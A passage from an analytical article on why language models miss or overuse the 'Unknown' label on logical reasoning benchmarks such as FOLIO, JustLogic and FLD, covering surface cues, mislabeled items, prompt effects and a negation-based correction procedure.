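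Olausson and colleagues print the reasoning for two mistakes of this kind. In one, Mike is an international student in the US who would need to apply for a permit called CPT to work. Students with an F1 visa need to apply for either CPT or another permit, OPT. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa "since he fits the criteria". This is the fallacy of the converse, which treats "if A, then B" as if it meant "if B, then A". The premises also allow Mike to have the other type of visa, J1.

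The other example is about whether Bonnie performs in school talent shows. According to one premise, she is either both a student at the school and very engaged with its events, or neither. The premises imply that she performs often in the first case and that she doesn't in the second. Both cases fit the premises, so the answer is Unknown.

GPT-4 considered both possibilities. In the first, it read a premise backwards but still reached the right result, which follows from other premises. In the second, it worked out that Bonnie would not be a student, but wrongly decided that this contradicted the premise about her, which explicitly allows it. It therefore ruled out the second possibility, which left only True. An Unknown is easy to miss this way, because ruling out either possibility leaves a definite answer.

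### Does the wording of the conclusion decide the direction?

The explanations so far predict different answers depending on whether the conclusion contains a negation and whether it sounds plausible. The table shows what a model would answer if it followed just one habit. The correct answer for all four conclusions is Unknown. The last one is an invented addition to the platypus story and is implausible because real platypuses lay eggs.

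| Conclusion | Assumes that what is not stated is not so | Calls any unproved conclusion False | Goes by plausibility | Prefers True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mike has an F1 visa" (plausible) | False | False | True | True |
| "Platypuses are reptiles" (implausible) | False | False | False | True |
| "*Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae" (negated, plausible) | True | False | True | True |
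| "Platypuses do not lay eggs" (negated, implausible) | True | False | False | True |

The first two habits are easy to confuse because both treat a lack of evidence as a reason to say no. They give different answers only when the conclusion contains a negation. Suppose the conclusion is that a moth does not have thin antennae, and the premises don't establish whether it does. A model with the first habit assumes the moth doesn't have them and answers True, while a model with the second answers False because the premises don't prove the conclusion. Whether a model favors True or False on Unknown items could therefore depend partly on how many of the conclusions are negated.

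GPT-4 answered True, False and True to the first three conclusions. Judging by plausibility alone would produce the same answers, although GPT-4's written reasoning about Mike and the platypuses gives other grounds. Plausibility could affect answers on FOLIO, because Han and colleagues wanted realistic stories and rewrote the 39% that had factual errors or biased content. But people who reviewed GPT-4's wrong answers on FOLIO attributed only about 5% to shortcuts based on common sense, compared with about 65% to a failure to build the chain of reasoning and 25% to faulty steps within it. The review covered wrong answers to items with all three labels, so the proportions could differ for items whose right answer is Unknown.

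Research on syllogisms (arguments with two premises, such as "all A are B; all B are C") has studied these influences more directly. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) tested models on problems from a test designed for people. On the English multiple-choice version, GPT-3.5 got 72.5% right when the content agreed with common beliefs and 25% when it didn't. GPT-4 got 90% and 80%. The second group probably contains only about 20 problems, so GPT-4's difference may be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's is too large for that. These scores show that plausibility affects accuracy, but they don't show which wrong answers it leads to.

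The same dataset marks two ways in which the form of an argument can mislead. One is the conversion error, which means reading "all A are B" as "all B are A", much as GPT-4 did with Mike's visa. *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023), an earlier study with a smaller version of the dataset, marks an Unknown problem for conversion error only if the error would make the conclusion seem to follow. The marked problems can therefore show conversion errors that lead a model to answer True, but not those that lead it to answer False.

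The other is the atmosphere effect, a tendency to accept conclusions that resemble the premises. For example, a premise containing "no" or "not" makes a negative conclusion more attractive. The moth story fits too, because one premise is that a moth is *not* a butterfly and the conclusion is that this moth does *not* have thin antennae.

A brief search found no study that divides wrong answers to Unknown questions by whether the conclusion is negated or plausible. A simple experiment could ask about every Unknown conclusion twice, once as written and once negated. A model that prefers True would answer True both times, while a model that goes by plausibility, or assumes anything unstated is false, would answer True to one version and False to the other.

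Huang and colleagues asked about FOLIO's formulas in both forms to combine the two answers into a better one, but they report the direction of errors only for the original conclusions. Asked once and without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 missed 8 of 69 Unknown items, answering True to 3 and False to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 13, answering True to 9 and False to 4. With so few errors, neither result is distinguishable from an even split. Combining the two answers raised Claude's misses to 21, of which 13 were True and 8 False. The researchers suggest checking the individual answers for a bias towards one label.

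## How far does the way a test is built decide which label is easiest?

The way a test is built can reverse the ranking of the labels. On FOLIO's English problems, 13 of 16 models had their lowest recall on Unknown, but on JustLogic, all ten models tested had their highest recall on Unknown. This seems to be because JustLogic's premises almost never mention its Unknown statements, which makes them easy to spot, and because nearly all the models answered Unknown more often than they should have.

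### JustLogic's results by label

Chen and colleagues added results for each label when they revised their paper in 2026. The test set has 1,050 items: 32.8% True, 32.3% False and 34.9% Unknown. The prompt defined the three answers and included three examples with written reasoning. These are the results for six of the models, with the last column calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Recall: True | Recall: False | Recall: Unknown | Unknown answers, as a share of all answers | False Unknowns, as a share of determinate items |
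|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 83.2% | 95.6% | 43.0% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.5% | 74.9% | 93.7% | 45.4% | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.6% | 69.3% | 95.5% | 43.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 45.1% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.1% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 35.0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 32.7% | 94.3% | 67.7% | 53% |

DeepSeek R1 answered only 350 of the items, and the other five answered all 1,050.

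Recall on Unknown can mislead when a model overuses the label. GPT-4o-mini correctly labeled 94.3% of the Unknown items, almost as many as GPT-5.5, but it also answered Unknown to more than half of the items whose answer was True or False, and fewer than half of its Unknown answers were right. GPT-5.5 also overused the label, but much less, and about 78% of its Unknown answers were right.

GPT-5.5 got about 102 determinate items wrong and answered Unknown on all but one or two of them, so its remaining weakness on this test is almost entirely a failure to find proofs that exist. Llama-3-8B, the only one of the ten models that did not overuse Unknown, confused True with False in about 64% of its errors on determinate items.

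Eight of the ten models did better on True than on False, which matches one part of the FOLIO pattern. For GPT-5.5, though, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### The same models on both tests

GPT-4o's recall on Unknown was 59% on FOLIO's English problems, in the tests by Karia and colleagues, and 93% on JustLogic. Its false Unknowns also rose, from 8% of determinate items on FOLIO to 35% on JustLogic, so the higher recall may partly reflect a greater tendency to answer Unknown.

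The difference between the two rates measures how well a model tells Unknown items from True and False ones. A model that answered Unknown at random would have a difference of zero, however often it gave that answer. For GPT-4o the difference is 51 points on FOLIO and 58 on JustLogic, so most of the rise in recall came from answering Unknown more often. For Llama-3-70B the difference rose from 43 points on FOLIO to 61 on JustLogic, which suggests that JustLogic's Unknown items were easier for that model to identify.

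The prompts differed as well as the tests. Karia and colleagues did not define the answers or give solved examples, so some of the change may come from the instructions rather than the test items.

### Statements that the premises never mention

To build an item, JustLogic's program first makes an argument with a known conclusion. One published example has three premises:

- Either relics are artifacts or dogs are capable of barking.
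- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- If dogs are capable of barking, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.

The conclusion is that fertilizers contain phosphorus. The program builds a True item from this conclusion and a False item from its negation. For an Unknown item, it uses another sentence on the same topic from its database. That could be "Fertilizers are expensive" (an invented example), which appears nowhere in the argument.

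This way of building the test creates a strong surface cue, because Unknown statements share much less wording with the premises than True or False ones do. Chen and colleagues found that the longest run of words shared by the statement and the premises averages 10.4 words for True items, 10.3 for False and 2.5 for Unknown. The premises contain 85% of the statement's content words for True items, 83% for False and 29% for Unknown.

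A simple rule can exploit this without any reasoning. It gives Unknown if the statement does not occur in the premises. Otherwise, it guesses False if the statement contains a negating phrase and True if it doesn't. The guess works because the program negates only about 30% of its conclusions, so most True statements are affirmative and most False ones, which negate the conclusion, are negative.

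Using only the text, this rule labels 71.8% of the items correctly, a higher score than six of the ten models. Its recall is 85.3% on Unknown and about 65% on both True and False. With the program's record of which sentences it used, the rule labels 79.6% of all items correctly, and its recall on Unknown rises to 94.6%, close to GPT-5.5's 95.6%.

The phrasing of the statements is a second cue. The program puts 94.2% of True statements and 99.1% of False ones in a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true", but only 37.9% of Unknown ones. It prints most Unknown statements exactly as they appear in the database. A rule that uses only the phrasing, not the premises, scores 66.4%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-4o, which was given the premises.

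### Do models rely on the cue?

Chen and colleagues rescored the models on only the items that the first rule gets wrong. Accuracy fell for all ten models, and the researchers concluded that the cue inflates weaker models' scores substantially and the strongest model's very little. Human participants did better on these items than on the rest of the test.

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the items that the rule gets right removes nearly all the Unknown ones. The published percentages fit the more accurate version of the rule, which gets 214 items wrong, about 97 of them True, 97 False and 20 Unknown. A model that does best on Unknown items will score lower on these 214 even if it never uses the cue.

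The last column below shows the score each model would get if its recall on each label stayed the same and only the mix of labels changed:

| Model | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the rule fails | Expected from the mix of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 83.2% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.8% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 55.1% | 55% |
| Llama-3-70B | 64.6% | 49.1% | 52% |
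| Llama-3-8B | 57.8% | 55.1% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 43.5% | 35% |

With 214 items, the margins of error are 5 to 7 points. The change in mix can therefore explain the whole fall for the first five models, and GPT-4o-mini did better than the mix predicts. These results show that easy Unknown items raise the overall scores, but they don't show that the models take the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues ran a more direct experiment by pairing each statement with the premises of a different item, making the premises irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini answered Unknown every time, compared with 67.7% of the time in the normal test. So its answers depend on whether the premises are relevant, even though it overuses Unknown.

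Answering Unknown when the premises never mention a statement is also valid reasoning, because in propositional logic consistent premises cannot settle a simple statement that does not occur in them. A careful person would use the same shortcut, and the participants in the JustLogic study seem to have found Unknown easier too. Their published scores imply that they got about 83% of the Unknown items right, against 68% of the others, though with only 18 participants the difference could be due to chance.

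JustLogic therefore provides good evidence that most of these models can recognize when premises are irrelevant, but very little evidence about the harder skill of recognizing when premises on the right subject still don't prove the conclusion.

### Unknown items that are nearly provable

Deleting the first premise of the fertilizer example turns it into a harder Unknown item. The other two premises still mention phosphorus in fertilizers, and each gives a condition that would make the statement true, but nothing establishes that either condition holds. A model can no longer get the answer by checking whether the statement appears in the premises.

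Morishita and colleagues make FLD's Unknown items in this way, starting with a complete proof and randomly removing some of the facts it depends on until the remaining facts neither prove nor refute the statement. Most of the proof may remain. However, this method does not always remove the surface cue. If the program had deleted the second and third premises of the fertilizer example instead of the first, the statement would not have appeared in the premises at all.

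FOLIO's Unknown items are more varied because people wrote the conclusions. "Joey is a wild turkey" resembles JustLogic's Unknown items, since the premises discuss wild turkeys but never mention Joey. "*Cerura vinula* is a pest" is much closer to being provable. *Cerura vinula* is a moth, so the answer would be True if the premises stated that all moths are pests instead of only some.

Nearly half of FOLIO's conclusions come from stories based on logical templates, which Han and colleagues built by chaining syllogisms. In the template they print, all S are M, all M are P, and a particular individual is either a C or a P. The conclusion labelled Unknown is that this individual is an S. The premises imply that every S is a P, but not that every P is an S, so a model that makes the conversion error could easily answer True.

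These differences probably help explain why models miss more Unknown items on FOLIO than on JustLogic, but the two tests also differ in language, logic and prompts. A cleaner experiment would use one program to make Unknown items with an unrelated statement and Unknown items with a missing premise, then compare a model's recall on the two.

FOLIO's construction doesn't make Unknown the hardest label for every model either. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025, on 203 FOLIO items. With chain-of-thought, False was by far the hardest label for the model, which got 27 of 61 False items right (44%), compared with 58 of 69 Unknown items (84%) and 65 of 73 True items (89%).

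The gap between False and Unknown is much too large to be chance, but something specific to the prompt or the scoring may have helped lower the Gemini model's score on False. Its 44% is surprisingly low for a model newer than GPT-4o, whose recall on False was 79% in the tests by Karia and colleagues. On JustLogic, Gemini got 75% of False items right.

### Answering without the premises

A test's content can also give away answers. Chen and colleagues measured this by removing the premises and asking models to judge each statement using only what they had learned in training. With three possible answers, random guessing would get 33.3% right.

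| Test | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| ProofWriter | 37.0% | 24.7% |
| JustLogic | 33.7% | 39.0% |

FOLIO's stories are mostly realistic, so a model can judge some conclusions from general knowledge, such as whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. ProofWriter's statements, such as whether Gary is red, are about invented characters.

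The advantage on FOLIO is smaller than it looks when compared with 33.3%, because always answering True would score 38.5% on the test set, only slightly below GPT-4's 40.0%. But the prompt told the models to expect roughly equal numbers of each answer, which would have discouraged them from always choosing True. When Chen and colleagues removed that instruction, accuracy on FOLIO differed from 33.3% by 9.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.1 points for Llama-3-70B.

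These scores are not divided by label, but knowledge of the world should affect the labels differently. It favors True or False, so it can help when one of those is correct and mislead when the answer is Unknown. It should be especially misleading on JustLogic's Unknown statements, because most of them are unaltered sentences from a database of general facts, and a model that answered from knowledge would call them True. High recall on Unknown therefore suggests that the models mostly followed the instruction to use only the premises.

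### Wrong labels

Some apparent errors come from mistakes in the benchmark, but JustLogic has very few of these. Chen and colleagues checked all 7,000 items, including those used for training, by trying every combination of true and false for the statements involved. The result matched the label on 6,972 items (99.60%).

FOLIO has more flawed items. In *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 534 items from the stories based on Wikipedia and removed 74. They judged 24 to have wrong answers and 37 to be too ambiguous. Nine more depended on common knowledge that the premises left out or contradicted, two had inconsistent premises, and two had vague premises or typos.

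Removing these items raised GPT-4's accuracy with chain-of-thought from 84.5% to 95.0%. The two scores imply that GPT-4 had matched the label on only 14 of the 74 removed items, when random guessing would have matched about 25. LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, matched 13 when it answered without written reasoning. Both models did worse than chance, which supports the view that many of these labels were wrong or debatable.

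Other researchers have produced quite different estimates of how many FOLIO labels are wrong:

| Source | Items checked | Labels judged wrong or suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 534 from Wikipedia-based stories | 24 (4.5%) |
| Olausson and colleagues | 204 in the validation set | 8 (3.9%) |
| Ni and colleagues | 1,001 in the training set | 3.8% |
| Ni and colleagues | 203 in the validation set | 1.5% |
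| *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* | 202 in the validation set | 17 (8.4%) |

The last three rows come from different methods. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, two reviewers with training in logic corrected the formulas by hand and then rechecked the labels. Ni and colleagues used language models to repair the formulas until a theorem prover produced the expected label. This favors the existing labels, because a repair counts as successful when it agrees with them. It also left 19% of the validation items unresolved, so 1.5% is probably too low.

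Some labels depend on how a reader interprets ambiguous wording. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* includes the example "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds". Suppose we learn that one of the pets is a monkey and are asked whether it is also a bird. The answer is False if "either … or" rules out being both, and Unknown if it doesn't.

### Are Unknown labels wrong more often?

The 28 disagreements on JustLogic are almost certainly all Unknown items whose statement can in fact be proved or refuted. Chen and colleagues found that the premises entail the intended conclusion in every item, and the True and False labels follow directly from that. The 28 items make up only about 1% of the Unknown items, too few to affect the results much.

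FOLIO may well show the same tendency, because a proof needs every step, and leaving out one piece of background knowledge can turn a True or False answer into Unknown. Zhang and colleagues point out that inconsistent translation can do the same. If one formula uses "CanFly" and the next uses "Fly", a theorem prover treats them as unrelated properties.

In one item that Zhang and colleagues removed, the premises give the architect Zaha Hadid's date of birth as 31 October 1950, and the question is whether she was born in 1982. The label is Unknown because no premise rules out being born twice. Most people would answer False, and a sensible model might too, but the benchmark would count that as a missed Unknown. Of the seven items that Zhang and colleagues print as examples of ambiguity or problems with common knowledge, six have the label Unknown. They chose these items as illustrations, so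 the proportion may not hold for all 74.

One of the seven is mislabeled in the other direction. It is labeled True, although the premises show only that a basketball team will have more income, not that the income will come from ticket sales.

Even the template that Han and colleagues print seems to mislabel a conclusion. It labels as True the conclusion that if the individual, *a*, is a C or a D, then it is not "either an A or a B". But the premises allow *a* to be an S, M, P, D and B, and nothing else, which would make the conclusion false. If *a* is neither a C nor a D, the conclusion is automatically true. As printed, it should therefore be labelled Unknown.

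Wrong labels could explain FOLIO's low recall on Unknown, depending on how they are distributed. The validation set has about 69 Unknown items. If all 17 labels corrected in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* were originally labeled Unknown, about a quarter of the Unknown labels would be wrong. A model that reasoned perfectly would then score only about 75% on those items, which is enough to produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's 20 points between False and Unknown. If the errors were spread evenly across the labels, they would lower recall on each by about 8 points and leave the ranking unchanged. The paper does not break down its corrections by label, but anyone could count them from the released data, which include the old and new labels for each conclusion.

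## How do the answer options and the input format change how often models say Unknown?

The answer options and input format can change how often models say Unknown by tens of percentage points. In a 2026 study, three models answered Unknown to about a third of the items whose correct answer was True or False once the prompt allowed Unknown. Two other models, which had to answer without written reasoning, answered Unknown to 41.5% and 72.6% of such items. The name of the third option and its place in the list have much less effect.

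### Adding an Unknown option

Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) objected in *WAKENLLM* that researchers usually ask whether a model's Unknown answers are honest rather than why it gives them. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* (2026), Ling and colleagues investigated Unknown answers to solvable problems by offering Unknown as an option and then removing it.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, all from the cheaper end of their makers' ranges, each received the same 500 determinate items from FLD and 500 from FOLIO, half of them True and half False. Each model received every item twice, once with a prompt that allowed only True or False and once with a prompt that also allowed Unknown ("Uncertain" for FOLIO). Both prompts included an instruction to reason step by step.

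Unknown was never the right answer to these items, but the models chose it 34.5% of the time when it was available, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. They chose it much more often on FLD (69.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, 42.4% for DeepSeek and 38.6% for Gemini) than on FOLIO (15.4% to 22.2%). GPT-5.4-nano answered Unknown to more FLD items than the 61.9% it got right without the option. The rate also depends on the number of proof steps and on a model's size and training, which later sections cover.

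These rates may not hold for the public versions of the models. Ling and colleagues tested copies that a partner company runs on its own hardware, and they report that these copies perform very differently from the public versions. The comparison between the two prompts is still fair, because the same copies answered both.

On 300 Unknown items from each benchmark, the models answered Unknown 85.1% of the time, about 51 percentage points more than on items whose correct answer was True or False. But on a test with equal numbers of True, False and Unknown items, only about 55% of their Unknown answers would be correct at these rates.

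Without an Unknown option, models get every Unknown item wrong. Adding the option raises accuracy by 85.1 points on Unknown items and lowers it by 19.8 points on True and False items. Overall accuracy therefore rises if more than about 19% of the items are Unknown. With equal numbers of the three labels, it rises by about 15 points.

Some researchers avoid the problem by testing only items whose answer is True or False. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), another paper by Ling and colleagues, leaves the Unknown label out of ProofWriter and FLD. Its stated reason is that an undecidable class would mix the tested method's failures with real undecidability. Leaving the label out makes the results easier to interpret, but they aren't comparable with scores on three labels, because guessing gets 50% right instead of 33% and the models can't make what may be their most common mistake.

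### The name and position of the option

Ling and colleagues also found that replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference in any of 12 comparisons. Moving the option to first, second or third place changed the rate of false Unknowns by at most 4.1 points, and presenting the answers as A, B and C changed it by at most 6.3 points.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the random word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". The rates differed by 2.5 points on average and by 6.2 at most. They conclude that having an extra option triggers the behavior, whatever the option means.

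The experiment doesn't establish that, because the prompt still included the instruction to determine whether the hypothesis was true, false or undetermined, and then listed the answers as True, False and Triangular. The models may have worked out, as a careful person would, that "Triangular" must stand for "undetermined", in which case they were responding to the meaning of the option. A better test would also remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

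Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect. Across four tests of science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and the models chose Unknown at most 7.4% of the time. Difficulty alone can't explain the contrast, since the models answered only 51% to 73% of the questions correctly on one of these tests, LogiQA, even without the option.

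But the multiple-choice instruction did not mention undetermined answers, and exam takers expect one of the listed answers to be right. On FLD and FOLIO, Unknown is a normal answer with a definite meaning, so a model that has looked for a proof and found none has a good reason to choose it, even if it overlooked one.

### Could the models have answered correctly?

Ling and colleagues argue that many wrong Unknown answers come from a bias towards that option, not from an inability to solve the problem. Their main evidence comes from rerunning the items that models had wrongly answered Unknown and making them choose True or False. The models were right 66.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

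A result of 66% is further from full knowledge than it may sound. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of these items and flips a coin on the rest. Its accuracy is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)/2.

For an accuracy of 66.1%, *a* is about 32%. So even by Ling and colleagues' own reasoning, the models could solve only about a third of the items and were guessing on the rest. The share they could solve ranges from 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and benchmark. It was lowest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where the model gave about a third of all the false Unknowns in the study. Its accuracy in the rerun was 52.5%, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

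Ling and colleagues call 32% a strict lower bound on the share of items the models can solve, but that holds only if the models do no better than a coin flip on the rest. A model with an incomplete proof might make an informed guess. If guesses on the unsolved items were right 60% of the time, the share would fall to about 15%.

The rerun also helped the models by showing them their earlier reasoning, followed by a message telling them to pay more attention and that the item could be reasoned out. This revealed that Unknown was wrong. A model that then succeeded may have found the proof on this second attempt, rather than having had the answer before and withheld it.

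The wording of such a message can greatly affect how many answers a model corrects. In *WAKENLLM*, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, retried FLD items that it had misjudged or whose Unknown label it could not explain. A brief notice of the error led it to the right label on 37% of them, mostly Unknown items. Detailed guidance did so on only 19%, mostly items labelled True or False.

The first run in the 2026 study, which allowed only True or False, can be used to estimate without any hint how many of these items the models could solve. Adding Unknown as an option moved 34.5% of the answers to Unknown but lowered accuracy by only 19.8 points. If accuracy on the other items stayed the same, the models had originally answered about 57% of the items that moved correctly. By the same formula, they could solve about 15% of those items and guessed on the rest. That 15% is about 5% of all the determinate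 items in the study. If the models could solve 32% of the items that moved, the figure would be 11%.

Comparing accuracy with 50% may still overstate a model's ability, because a model that finds no proof may choose False when Unknown is not allowed, as GPT-4 did in the platypus example. If 60% of the items wrongly marked Unknown were False, always choosing False would give 60% accuracy on them. Separate results for True and False items would show whether the model was doing this.

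One of the paper's own examples shows the problem. Its premises are that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, and that all wage earners are human, so Jack must be human. He is also "either a human or a phone". If this rules out being both, he is not a phone, and the statement that he is a thing and an iPhone is False.

GPT-5.4-nano's mistake was to miss the proof that Jack is not a phone. It wrote that Jack could be human without being a phone, so the premises did not entail the statement and the answer was Uncertain. This reasoning supports Unknown, because a statement that the premises do not entail is not necessarily False. Ling and colleagues instead judge that the reasoning matches the label False and that only the final answer was wrong. When the prompt allowed only True and False, the model answered False, but it could have done so without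 finding the proof.

An FLD example is better evidence for their view. Without an Unknown option, GPT-5.4-nano combined five facts to prove that "Kendra is presidential". With the option, it recognized that it needed to show that "that greenbottle is a thirstiness", noted that no fact on the list stated this, and answered Unknown, although the statement follows from other facts. The option may have led the model to stop searching too soon, which would be a real effect of the prompt but a different one from finding the answer and then replacing it with Unknown. The two runs could also have differed by chance.

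### What the written reasoning contains

Ling and colleagues looked for signs of the right answer in the models' written reasoning, using a small language model trained to judge whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Across all determinate items, this classifier failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the reasoning texts when the models had no Unknown option and 37.0% when they had one. This 2.6-point rise is much smaller than the 19.8-point fall in accuracy, which suggests that the option affects the final answer more than the reasoning.

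The result is much weaker for the items that matter most, those the models wrongly answered Unknown. The reasoning pointed to the correct answer in 40.6% of these cases, to the opposite answer in 37.4%, and to neither in 22.1%. When it did point to an answer, it was right only 52% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the correct answer can be recovered for every false Unknown.

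The classifier may also label a text True or False when the text gives no definite answer. It can process only short texts, so the researchers split long ones into overlapping pieces and used the verdict from the piece with the strongest evidence for or against the statement. If a model first gives a reason for True and then explains why that reason isn't enough, the classifier may still label the text True.

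For the same items, the reasoning from the run without the option was slightly more informative. When it supported one answer, that answer was right 58.2% of the time, close to the 57% estimated above. The option therefore seems to make the reasoning worse on these items, as it did in the Kendra example.

Two other experiments give little evidence of whether the models could have solved the items. About two thirds of the false Unknowns recurred in all three further attempts, whereas 8% would have if the attempts were independent. The errors are therefore not random, but they would also recur if the problems were too hard for the models. Asked to explain their Unknown answers, the models attributed at least 94.6% of them to insufficient information and almost none to the difficulty of the problem, but a model that overlooked a proof would give the same explanation.

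The paper claims more than the evidence supports. Offering Unknown as an option makes these models choose it on some problems that they can solve, but for most false Unknowns there is no good evidence that they could have found the correct answer.

### Answering without written reasoning

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 204 FOLIO items written as formulas, using a prompt that allowed only a label in the reply. GPT-5.2 answered Unknown to 88.4% of the Unknown items but also to 41.5% of the items labeled True or False. For Claude, the figures were 81.2% and 72.6%.

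Claude's two rates differ by only 9 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so there is no clear evidence that it could tell Unknown items from determinate ones under these conditions. It answered only 30 of the 135 determinate items correctly, while GPT-5.2 answered 69 correctly. GPT-5.2 confused True with False on only 10 items, and Claude did so on 7.

The prompt defined all three labels and told the models not to answer Unknown because they were unsure of their own reasoning, but this evidently did not prevent the problem. Huang and colleagues also report that, while they were developing their method, discouraging Unknown answers in general did not consistently reduce them and sometimes caused errors on items whose correct answer was Unknown.

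The ban on written reasoning probably caused many of the false Unknowns. A model that can't write down intermediate conclusions has to find an entire multi-step proof before it answers. If it fails, it can't distinguish the item from one that has no proof. The ban should therefore reduce recall on True and False much more than on Unknown.

Results from other studies fit this explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, the three models tested by Ling and colleagues gave false Unknowns on 15% to 22% of FOLIO's determinate items. Karia and colleagues' counts show that even the older GPT-4o did so on only about 8% when it reasoned step by step. These comparisons involve different models and prompts, and both use English sentences instead of formulas. *QMFOL* provides a cleaner comparison because it tested GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. The model's results were much more even across the labels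 with reasoning.

Huang and colleagues warn that their test does not measure the best that either model can do on FOLIO. A prompt that allowed reasoning could change both the starting accuracy and how much their method helps.

Faulty formulas may also account for some of the false Unknowns. Reviewers for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* found that 42.5% of the 275 formulas they examined were wrong. Some had typing errors, mismatched brackets or inconsistent names, and others left out information stated in the English sentence. Errors like these can make a proof impossible, which makes Unknown the right answer for the formulas the model reads.

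The solver's verdict differed from the benchmark's label on 18% of items, or about 37 in a set of this size. If all of these were items labeled True or False whose proofs fail, they could explain up to 37 of GPT-5.2's 56 false Unknowns. The real number is probably lower, because formula errors can also change labels in other ways. Even 37 such items could explain less than half of Claude's 98 false Unknowns.

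### Asking about the opposite statement

Negating a statement swaps True and False but leaves Unknown unchanged, and Huang and colleagues used this rule to correct answers. Their program works as follows:

1. It asks the model about H and not-H separately. If one answer is True and the other False, it accepts them.
2. If either answer is Unknown, it repeats that question and tells the model to name the missing premise if it still answers Unknown.
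3. If only one answer is now definite, the program uses it to label H. For example, True for not-H means False for H.
4. If both answers are still Unknown, it asks two yes-or-no questions: do the premises entail H, and do they entail not-H? One yes and one no settle the label. Any other combination leaves it as Unknown.
5. If both answers are definite but contradict each other, such as True for both, it asks the model to choose between the two possible labels for H.

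In one example, the statement is that the Picuris Mountains are in New Mexico. This is true in reality, and GPT-5.2 answered True when asked once, but the benchmark's label is False. In the longer procedure, GPT-5.2 answered Unknown for the statement and True for its negation, so the program changed the answer to False. In another example, the statement is that the mountains are in Texas, and the benchmark's label is Unknown. GPT-5.2 first answered False, but the longer procedure found no support for the statement or its negation and correctly returned Unknown.

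The published percentages imply these counts:

| Result | GPT-5.2, asked once | GPT-5.2, full procedure | Claude, asked once | Claude, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown items answered correctly, of 69 | 61 | 61 | 56 | 48 |
| Determinate items answered correctly, of 135 | 69 | 78 | 30 | 52 |
| Determinate items answered Unknown | 56 | 49 | 98 | 72 |
| True and False confused | 10 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
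| Overall accuracy | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |

GPT-5.2 gained nine correct answers on determinate items, with no net loss on Unknown ones. Claude gained 22 on determinate items and lost eight on Unknown ones. Both improvements in overall accuracy are larger than chance would explain, with 95% intervals of 1.5 to 7.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.4 to 10.3 points for Claude.

The procedure increased Claude's correct definite answers (True or False) from 30 to 52, but also increased its wrong ones from 20 to 32. Whether this is an improvement in practice depends on how much harm a wrong definite answer does. For GPT-5.2, wrong definite answers fell from 18 to 16.

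Accuracy drops on Unknown items because the program always chooses the definite answer when the other answer is Unknown. A wrong definite answer to just one of the two questions is therefore enough to mislabel the item. If a model wrongly gives a definite answer 10% of the time on each question, and its errors on the two questions are independent, it will do so at least once on 19% of Unknown items.

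Claude missed 19% of the Unknown items when asked once. If it made independent errors at that rate on H and not-H, it would miss about 34%, but it missed 30% with the full procedure. GPT-5.2 missed 12% with either method, perhaps because its errors on H and not-H tended to occur on the same items or because it made fewer errors on the negated statements.

The procedure needs an average of 4.4 questions per item for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with asking the original question that many times and taking the most common answer. Extra questions alone are not enough to raise accuracy, though, since an earlier three-question version left GPT-5.2's accuracy at 63.2% on 500 training items and slightly increased its use of Unknown. The final version reached 68.2% on the same items and reduced Unknown answers from 54.4% to 39.6%.

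### Getting Unknown from yes-or-no questions

A test can also produce the label Unknown without offering it to the model. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) asked four small models whether the premises of each of 204 FOLIO items entail H, and then whether they entail not-H. The models could answer only yes or no, again without written reasoning. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to yes.

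H counted as True if the probability of yes for H was at least 60% and at least 10 points higher than for not-H. It counted as False if the reverse held, and as Unknown in all other cases. A model can therefore receive the label Unknown by answering no for both H and not-H, which is correct for an Unknown item, or by answering yes for both with similar confidence, which is a contradiction.

Qwen2.5-3B usually answered no to both questions and was labelled Unknown on 92.6% of items. TinyLlama-1.1B leaned towards yes on both questions for every item, but it was still labelled True or False on 79.4% of them because one yes was usually more than 10 points stronger than the other.

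The table shows how often each model's answers were labeled Unknown. The last two columns are recalculated from the study's overall results, for a reason explained below.

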